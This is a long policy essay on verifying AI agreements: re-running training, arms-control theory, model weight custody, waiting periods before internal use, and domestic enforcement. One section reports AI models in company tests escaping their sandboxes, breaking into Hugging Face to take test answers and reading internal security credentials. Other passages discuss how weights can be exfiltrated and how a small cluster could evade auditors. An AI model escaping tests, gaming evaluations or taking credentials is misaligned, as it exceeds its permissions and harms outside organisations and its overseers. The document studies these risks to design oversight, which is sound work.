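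Verifying training by re-running part of it would be expensive but not unreasonable. Checking 1% of a three-month run on 30,000 chips would occupy 300 trusted chips for three months, with each hour of the original run taking them about four days to repeat. The verifier could also search all the committed training data for forbidden material and use the repeated hours to confirm that the operator trained on that data. A short period of training on something else might go undetected, since a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of including any particular hour.

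Cryptographic proofs are much further from being useful here. FlashProve does not cover training, and even if a proof system for training matched its efficiency, proving an entire 10^26-operation run would take at least 7 × 10^27 operations, as much computation as 70 such runs.

Verifying inference first makes sense if governments want to be able to pause soon. A lasting agreement would also need training verification, because a rule that allows no new models for decades is unlikely to hold. The harder methods will take the longest to develop, which is an argument for funding them now.

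### What is ready now

Governments could require logs and compute disclosures immediately, because companies already track who uses their chips. Auditors could check the totals against electricity bills and chip purchases, and interview staff. This would catch careless companies, but Dean and Larsen acknowledge that it would not be enough against a company trying to cheat.

Current chips also support attestation, though physical attacks remain a problem. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on an AI verification meeting, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. An auditor could then confirm that customers are getting the model that passed its safety tests. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt this, since it would also help them notice if an intruder had swapped or altered a model.

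Re-running samples needs no scientific breakthrough, but somebody still has to build the trusted machines and persuade operators to use software that gives repeatable results. Current sensors have worked on one chip in a laboratory. FlashProve is a working prototype for short requests.

These methods do not yet give a government a way to confirm that a rival's data centres are doing only permitted work. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them reopen for permitted work. An inspector can easily check a shutdown by reading the electricity meter, since switching off a cluster of 30,000 chips cuts demand on the grid by about 42 megawatts.

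## Why states may refuse checks that would work

A government may refuse even a reliable check, because a rival could use the access that proves compliance to learn where to strike or what to copy. American officials made this objection to biological weapons inspections in 2001, and it also applies to AI data centres.

### Too little access or too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states rarely agree to limit their arms, when both would usually gain from keeping the same balance of power at a lower cost. The common explanation, that each fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. Something must therefore stop states from allowing such inspections.

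Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. A deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay, which, leaving out a discount for future payoffs, means that

[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is what a cheating state loses if the deal ends, G is what it gains by getting the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of p = 20%, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 2, d must be at least 50%. If satellites and spies can provide that, the states need no inspectors.

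If an agreement can only be checked from inside, the monitored state has to let inspectors in, and they will also see other things, such as the layout of a base or the weak points of a factory. The monitoring state can't credibly promise never to use this knowledge. Beyond some level of access, it would gain more by attacking, or by racing ahead with what it has learned, than by keeping the agreement. The monitored state will therefore refuse to allow more access than that.

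A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the monitored state can safely give enough access to deter cheating. If deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection and the state can safely allow 70%, any level in that range suits both sides. But if faster technology raises p to 25%, deterrence requires a 73% chance, which is more than the state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if access posed no danger, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state could accept more inspectors.

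They use this reasoning to explain why Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors searching his palaces could have learned how to reach him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. This account fits the late 1990s better than the years before 1995, when Iraq did have a biological programme to hide.

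A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France or anyone else to find out.

### Biology, nuclear material and AI training

The danger from access depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, measure it in two ways. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from peaceful ones, and where it is low, inspectors need more access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and where it is high, the same access gives away more. They applied both measures to 24 technologies used in weapons, and some of their results are as follows:

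| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside. They learn little there about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets about civilian reactors, but they did not mention any risk to the rest of the country's defences.

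Biology is in the worst position, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", because its equipment is both dual-use and common across the economy. The biological weapons treaty is the only agreement they found in this group, and they count it as support for their theory because its parties can't verify it. Their case is weaker when they contrast biology with chemistry, which is just as widespread in industry but does have inspectors. They group chemistry with nuclear material because chemical weapons have few military roles, but they describe biological weapons as similarly confined to specialised units. Chemical weapons require recognisable factories, which probably explains more of the difference.

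Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors read its code, and governments will use AI in so many weapons and products that they won't allow that inspection. This seems right for AI in general, but a limit on large training runs is easier to verify because it applies whatever the model is for, so inspectors only have to recognise a large run.

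Coe and Vaynman note that in the 1920s and 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones, but it would have sacrificed the vehicles' value to the economy. A limit on large training runs would directly restrict only a few companies, though the products those companies gave up could be very valuable.

AI training is therefore closer to warships than to biology in distinguishability, at least while frontier runs need thousands of chips. It is already close to biology in integration, since the same cluster may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. States have reached agreements on technologies like warships by relying on their own intelligence or by limiting where inspectors could go. Neither would be enough for AI, because nobody can reliably tell from outside a building what its chips are computing.

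Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how states use such technologies, rather than whether they develop or possess them. They acknowledge that a government could then respond only after the damage was done.

### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that accept inspections must agree on how much doubt to tolerate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that neither number came from a technical expert; each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

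Science couldn't settle the matter because seismologists could calculate the chance of finding a secret test, but not what chance was enough to protect a country. In a hypothetical year with 50 suspicious tremors, one of them a secret test, three random visits would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If five were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 28% and 55%.

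The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so the numbers were not the only obstacle to a deal. The treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal, so it did not require visits.

Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a full test ban assumed this would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley expects the same argument over AI. If governments could locate 98.5% of the world's chips, one official might call that a great success and another might say the missing 1.5% makes any treaty worthless.

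### How the problems feed each other

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that in AI each of these problems makes the others worse. He works through an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and let monitors follow it. Failing to declare such a run would be a breach, but declared runs could be any size. Companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed office would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

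Both countries would get warning of what the other was building, which Daley considers a weaker but more plausible bargain than a cap on capabilities. Even this would be hard to verify, because of a cycle:

1. A country fears that a rival will learn too much from its records, so it restricts them.
2. With less information, the rival is less sure that the country is complying.
3. Better AI analysis recovers some of the lost certainty, but also extracts more secrets from whatever the country does share.
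4. Opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter monitoring.
5. Stricter monitoring makes the original fear worse.

Even a series of reports that a data centre is complying could reveal how often a company runs large experiments and when its next model is due, if combined with information about the centre's power use, hiring and chip deliveries. A country would also have to consider what future AI systems might extract from records its rival had stored.

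Daley's argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how strong the effect is at each step. If better analysis restores a lot of certainty and reveals few secrets, the cycle could die out. He also assumes that both countries want the warning, and acknowledges that a country that expects to gain a lasting lead would not.

### Revealing less

States have reduced this danger before. In the early 1980s the United States wanted to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles by inspecting any site at any time, but American officials then realised they could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to the most sensitive American factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some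 violations, but the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

Cryptographic proofs are a digital version of this. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues for using them to check developers' claims. A verifier might learn only whether a training run stayed below the agreed limit. But if the verifier could choose a new limit each time, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow the size of a run to one of 1,024 ranges, so the two sides would have to fix the questions in advance.

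Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He says researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile government. Proofs for large training runs are also still far too expensive.

Harack and colleagues, at Oxford and elsewhere, propose a data centre that both sides trust. Each country would first check the building's chips and software. Simpler verification hardware would collect evidence at other data centres, and the trusted centre would examine their confidential records and release only the result. Harack and colleagues forecast that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, even under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that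 armed forces use the same technology.

A shared data centre resembles a neutral inspector, which Coe and Vaynman also consider as a possible solution. A neutral inspector could see everything and report only whether a country was complying. But this works only if each side believes that the other hasn't recruited the inspector, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason to doubt this. With a shared data centre, the equivalent fear is a hidden flaw in a chip or a program. Engineers can search for one before the centre opens, which is an advantage over trying to establish whether a person is a spy, but they might miss it.

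*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the United States and China could verify. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight (such as audits and interviews), proof (such as cryptographic proofs) and infrastructure (such as chip registers, sensors and a shared data centre). The approaches create different risks. An auditor may remember a secret, a proof may reveal little but cover only one computation, and equipment in a data centre may contain a hidden way to send information out.

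Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing and collaboration with public authorities. Such joint research could still give negotiators an agreed set of facts. Daley's model is a group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments used them in a treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing.

### Finding a violation in time

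Detection prevents little if it comes after the forbidden work has succeeded. Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days. Analysts notice the site after 20 days and need another 15 to agree that it looks suspicious. They give the other government 14 days to explain, then spend 30 days negotiating a visit. By the time inspectors arrive, 79 days have passed, and governments have 11 days to decide what to do and stop the run. If the run took only 30 days, the developer would have the trained weights before anyone had asked for an explanation.

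For this reason Daley wants chips to report on a training run while it is happening, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on a quick procedure for challenges. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons from nuclear treaties for AI negotiators, recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. This would save time in a crisis, since inspectors would already have offices, equipment and some experience working together.

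Governments must also act on the violations they detect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection deters cheating only because the other side then ends the deal. If governments responded to only half of the violations they detected, the 50% chance of detection in the earlier example would no longer be enough, and monitors would have to catch every attempt.

Governments may hesitate to punish a suspected violation because the evidence may be ambiguous, publishing it may expose a spy, and a trade war may hurt both sides. Daley suggests graduated penalties, from closer inspection to suspending access to each other's markets. Mild penalties are easier to impose, but they would do little to deter a country that expected a finished model to give it a decisive advantage.

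### When a lead is worth more than restraint

A country that is confident of winning a lasting lead may refuse any agreement, however good the checks are. Suppose a government values a lasting lead at 100, a rival's lasting lead at −100, and a balance under an agreement at 0. It also thinks that an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −500. If it has a chance w of winning otherwise, the race is worth

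0.9 × [100w − 100 × (1 − w)] − 0.1 × 500

If the government has an 80% chance of winning, this comes to 4, so the government prefers to race. If it has a 70% chance, this comes to −14, and the government prefers the agreement. Its rival, with a 20% or 30% chance, would want the agreement in either case. But if each government believes it has an 80% chance, neither will sign.

The result also depends on how long a lead lasts. If a lead would soon fade and was worth only 20, even a government certain of winning would prefer restraint. Better verification can't settle a disagreement about what a lead is worth, though it can reassure a government that wants restraint but fears being cheated.

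When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Verification could show whether China had paused, but Vance did not promise that the United States would pause if China did.

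Some American analysts reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as an industrial competition over computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. Inspectors can count chips and factories, so this doesn't show that verification would fail. It better supports an objection on economic grounds, because a limit on computing power could hold back far more of the economy than a limit on missiles does.

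### Where the official talks stand

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced this as a formal result of the summit, while the United States made no matching statement. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which Chinese officials could reasonably take as a reason to say less.

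Some supporters want the talks to stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that technical experts exchange good practices without negotiating anything like an arms treaty or discussing American restrictions on chip exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also left out those restrictions when he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York that September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but it also set aside the subject closest to counting chips.

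Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system later that month, but Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents planned to continue the talks in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19.

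None of these plans would let one country check the other's training runs. The alert system would depend on each government to report serious incidents involving its own country's models, much as the biological weapons treaty depends on each state to describe its own laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (November 17, 2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

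## Holding a dangerous model: custody, internal use and copies

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and leaves the developer with a file containing the model. Chip registers, logs and current sensors can help an outsider notice the run, but they provide no information about the file once it sits unused on a disk. A ban on possessing a model would therefore need other kinds of evidence.

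### Stockpiles, cultures and files

How well inspectors can check a ban on possession depends on what is banned. Chemical weapons are an easy case because inspectors can count the shells and tanks of agent stored in bunkers. They also watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agent, a job that ended in 2023. A state that wanted a new arsenal would have to build or convert a factory.

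Disease agents are harder to account for. After doctors eradicated smallpox, governments agreed that only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, would keep the virus. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s. The official list of holders had been wrong for decades, even though nobody had been cheating.

Model weights are closer to the vials than to the shells:

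| | Chemical stockpile | Pathogen culture | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting** | Inspectors can count every shell | Inspectors can count only the vials they find | Inspectors can count only the copies they find |
| **Destroying** | Takes years, in front of inspectors | Takes an hour, but a vial elsewhere may survive | Takes seconds, but a copy elsewhere may survive |
| **Regrowing** | Needs a factory | Needs a few live cells and some days | Needs one copy and a few hours; without a copy, needs a new training run |
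| **Stealing** | The owner can see what is missing | A drop is enough, and the vial still looks full | The thief gets the whole model, and the original stays in place |

An inspector who watches a company wipe its disks cannot confirm that no other copy of the model exists. Suppose 20 employees had access to a model before a government banned it, and each had an independent 1% chance of having kept a copy. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, however carefully the company wipes its own machines.

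A realistic rule would therefore name the organisations that may hold a model, set out how they must guard it, and require everyone else to delete it. Inspectors could check whether those organisations were guarding the model as required, but not whether everyone else had deleted it.

### Where the weights sit

A model in use exists in many places at once. During training, the developer saves copies at intervals in case something fails. When the model goes into service, each group of chips that answers requests loads its own copy. The 500-billion-weight model from the first section takes up one terabyte, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy needs at least 13 chips and in practice probably 16. A service running on 10,000 chips would hold about 600 copies, perhaps in a cloud company's data centers.

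The people who can reach those copies include the engineers who keep the service running, the researchers who fine-tune the model and the cloud company's administrators. An outsider who obtains one of their passwords or keys may also reach the copies. To steal the model, a thief must get onto a machine that can read the weights, copy them and move the copy out unnoticed, though an employee can skip some of those steps.

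The size of the model file gives some protection against theft. At a gigabit a second, one terabyte takes a little over two hours to send. A company can make the theft much slower by limiting each group of machines to the traffic its customers need. A group that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 40 kilobytes a second, and at that rate the file would take 289 days to send. The limit has to apply to each group separately, because a popular service as a whole might send out a thousand times as much text, and a theft hidden in that traffic could finish within seven hours. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building.

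Companies can also encrypt stored weights, which makes a stolen file useless without the key. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so encryption works best for a model nobody is using.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him giving better security for the weights as one of the two main reasons. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and built computing clusters with tightly limited access to make its models harder to steal. The number of flaws repaired does not show how serious they were or how many remain. An outside auditor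 could hire people to attack the new clusters and report how far they got. Even if the attacks failed, that would not rule out that someone had copied an earlier model before the repairs.

### Publishing weights, and the months before others catch up

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run, study and modify it. The developer can later remove the file from its own website, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using and sharing it. The developer also can't repair safeguards in those copies. Even a limited release can have the same result. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network.

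In late 2026 the best models with published weights are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". If so, perfect custody of a closed American model would usually keep its abilities out of general circulation for less than a year, unless Chinese developers stopped publishing. Distillation could shorten that period without any theft.

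A few months can still help defenders who know what is coming. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company kept the weights but let selected organisations use the model as a service to find and repair flaws in their own software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

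The restriction therefore lasted about two months. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that is right, defenders had a head start on attackers who relied on published models. But Anthropic alone decided who got access and when the restriction would end, and no outsider could check whether a copy had leaked in the meantime.

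### Harm before release

METR warned in January 2025 that models could do harm while their developers were still testing them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case of this. MacCarthy and Beier use it, along with other badly designed company experiments, to argue for rules on development.

According to OpenAI (2026), its staff were measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. To do this, they had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters used on customers' requests. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a way out, broke into the AI firm Hugging Face and took answers to the test from its database. OpenAI thinks the models were fixated on solving the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and stopped it.

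OpenAI's technical report followed in August. It found, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool OpenAI uses to monitor its own security. Passwords and keys like these also protect model weights, so a company protecting a model from theft now has to treat the models it runs as possible intruders.

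Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Meta reported similar behaviour in its own tests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also lists Google among the companies whose models escaped test environments that summer.

A declaration about a model's internal use can be false because the holder does not know what the model has done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards. If a regulator had asked during that week whether any OpenAI model had attacked an outside system, the company could have said no in good faith. Biological weapons declarations, by contrast, failed mainly because governments lied or were careless.

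OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The groups published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI's own report is the only full account of the weeks before and the days after.

One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. OpenAI has not said that it deleted the prototype, and outsiders have only the company's word that nobody uses it.

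### The European research exemption

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before it goes on the market or into service. This lets researchers experiment without first meeting rules written for products. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A model that escapes from a laboratory by accident does not fit that definition well.

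There is now a dispute over whether the exemption covers the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the problem in October, after the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The Office had judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to either incident, because both happened during tests.

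The counterargument is that the Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks from development, and a company that let a model escape during a test may have assessed those risks badly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans made roughly this argument to Bloomberg.

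Each reading has support in the text, and the answer may differ from model to model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside "an even more capable pre-release model". This wording suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If so, an exemption for work before a model reaches the market should not protect tests of it. The pre-release model is a harder case, because the exemption, read literally, could cover it for as long as OpenAI only experimented with it. The law would then be weakest for a powerful model that its developer never sells.

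By December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies, possibly that month or in January, and that this could lead to fines. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU.

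### Waiting before using a new model

Companies have begun to set their own limits on internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Developers would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. According to Johnson, it has also withheld one frontier model from full internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

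Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short time to examine a new model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, sets out at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods, which is four weeks, or twice as long.

The wait would also slow AI progress somewhat. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates of the delay from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland is highly uncertain about the figures for the longer wait and generously assumes that it would apply to every small improvement in a model.

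A waiting period would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a developer has to test the model during the wait and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. The rule is useful because it stops a developer from relying on an unexamined model for its most important work. Such a model could, for example, tamper with its successor or write insecure code that staff would later depend on.

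### How an outsider could check a wait

To check that a developer has waited before using a model internally, an outsider first has to know when the waiting period began. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash of each version of the weights. For a set number of days afterwards, nobody could use that version for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. Because any change to the weights changes the hash, a developer could not register a half-trained model early and then use the finished one on the day training ended.

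The developer could continue to train the model during the wait. The rule would apply only to a model family with a version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. With that baseline, a company could not keep avoiding the rule by releasing a series of slightly better models, because the improvements would eventually add up to a substantial one. Someone would still have to measure capability and decide what "substantially" means, which brings back the difficulties of a capability rule.

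The auditor then has to confirm that nobody used the model early. A supplement to Dean and Larsen's proposal covers checking such delays with the same audited logs they propose for computing. An auditor could search the logs for any internal job that ran the new model before the permitted date. If the company had disguised the new model under an older model's name, re-running a sample of the jobs with the older weights would give different answers.

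According to Lifland, the auditor would also have to rule out three other possibilities. The company might release the model to customers immediately, use it for AI research through the public service, and bring the results back inside. It might use a competitor's new model. Or it might run the forbidden model on computers the auditor does not know about.

The amount of computing involved makes the last of these hard to detect. Suppose 200 researchers each use ten AI agents, and every agent writes 50 tokens a second. At two operations per weight for each token, the 500-billion-weight model would need

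(200 × 10 × 50 × 10^12) / (4 × 10^14) = 250 chips

In a company with a million H100-equivalents, that is 0.025% of the total. Dean and Larsen hope to keep the error in their audited accounts to about 6%, which is 240 times as large, so these chips would not be noticeable in the totals. A company that wanted thousands of agents for every researcher would need far more chips and would be easier to catch.

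People are probably the better source of evidence here. Two hundred researchers who use a model every day know which model it is, and so do the staff who maintain it. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", and evaluators who work alongside the staff might notice a forbidden model in daily use. Meselson and colleagues similarly suggested long stays by foreign scientists at biological laboratories. But Anthropic chose to let the evaluators in, and a company that planned to break the rule might not do so unless a law required it.

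Researchers also disagree about whether a wait is the right thing to verify. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a wait with a cap on the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. They find the cap about as good or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect over the long term. They think the two are close enough that if one is much easier to get adopted, governments should choose that one. The audits needed for a cap would also provide much of the checking that a wait requires.

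### A silent file and the computers that run it

Holding a model seems to be the hardest stage to verify, because a stored copy emits nothing and a thief can copy the model without removing the original. The usual reply is that a stored model harms nobody until someone runs it, and running a large model requires expensive chips that draw power and give off heat.

How well this reply holds depends on how much someone must use the model to cause the harm. Sixteen H100s can run one copy of the 500-billion-weight model. They draw about 22 kilowatts and could generate roughly six pages a second at best, or half a million pages a day. A criminal group planning a break-in, or a small team that wanted advice on a weapon, would need no more than that. Sixteen chips is exactly the threshold below which MIRI's draft treaty would not require owners to register, and satellites could not find them.

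Someone who wanted the model to do the work of a large organisation would be much easier to find. Running 100,000 agents at 50 tokens a second would take about 12,500 chips and 17.5 megawatts, enough that satellite images and electricity records could help locate the site. For a government, computing power may matter more than possession of the model file. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and argues that this increasingly gives it more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers. If China stole the best American model now, it could run only about a ninth as many copies as the United States.

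A rule on possession can therefore be partly verified. Auditors can check how declared companies guard their weights, and the search for undeclared clusters can reveal someone using a stolen model on a large scale. Neither method would detect a single copy on 16 chips, and better software will reduce the number of chips a given ability needs. Protection against small groups has to come almost entirely from preventing the first copy from getting out.

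## Rules inside one country: licences, audits and courts

Keeping the first copy of a dangerous model from getting out is mainly a job for the government of the country where its developer works. A treaty body has to ask a state for access and can do little if the state refuses. A government can search a company on its own territory under a warrant, make staff testify under oath, refuse a licence, protect employees who report violations, and imprison the people responsible. Iraq gave UN inspectors comparable powers only after it had lost a war. Rules on developing and holding dangerous models are therefore much easier to verify within one country than between rivals, but only if the country's laws use these powers, which the AI laws of 2026 mostly don't.

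### How the biological ban works at home

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory. The United States passed a law for this purpose in 1990, under which anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life.

That offence turned out to be too narrow. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, for lying on the order. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress added an offence that the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes as broader. Section 175(b) of the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) allows up to ten years in prison for possessing an agent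 of a type or quantity "not reasonably justified" by research, protection or another peaceful purpose.

This applies the treaty's general purpose criterion through criminal law. An inspector who sees only a flask can't tell what it is for, but a detective can also read the owner's emails, trace payments and question colleagues. The U.S. Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) also lets the Attorney General seek a warrant to seize an agent that has "no apparent justification" for peaceful purposes, before proving anyone guilty.

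American law restricts possession of several dozen of the most dangerous biological agents and toxins, whatever the purpose. A laboratory must register with the Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. Staff need an FBI background check, and the programme must approve any transfer between laboratories. Possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime, so prosecutors don't have to show what the owner meant to do with it.

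The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that its inspectors made 196 visits in 2024 and that it denied 18 people access to select agents. Its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* requires a laboratory with serious or repeated faults to correct them within 30 days or follow an agreed plan, and allows the programme to suspend dangerous work immediately.

The programme has still missed many cases. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, an account of a federal notice, counts at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at unregistered facilities since 2003, or roughly four or five a year. Routine inspections are unlikely to find such cases, because inspectors visit registered laboratories. In December 2022 a local code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running out of a supposedly empty warehouse and found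 an unlicensed laboratory with nearly 1,000 mice and containers of infectious material. Federal officials reported no listed agents there, though a congressional committee criticised them for not testing the samples.

Registered laboratories can fail too. In 2015 a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that an army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had sent out as dead. Dugway had been making this mistake for about a decade, and its shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories. The army could have given inspectors a false answer in good faith, as OpenAI could have in the week after its models attacked Hugging Face.

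Even a government with full police powers has trouble finding what nobody has declared, but it can follow up a clue more easily at home than abroad. In Reedley, officials got a warrant and searched the warehouse about three months after the code officer saw the hose. By contrast, Western governments have been trying to get into Russia's main military biological laboratories since the early 1990s.

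### What the AI laws require at each stage

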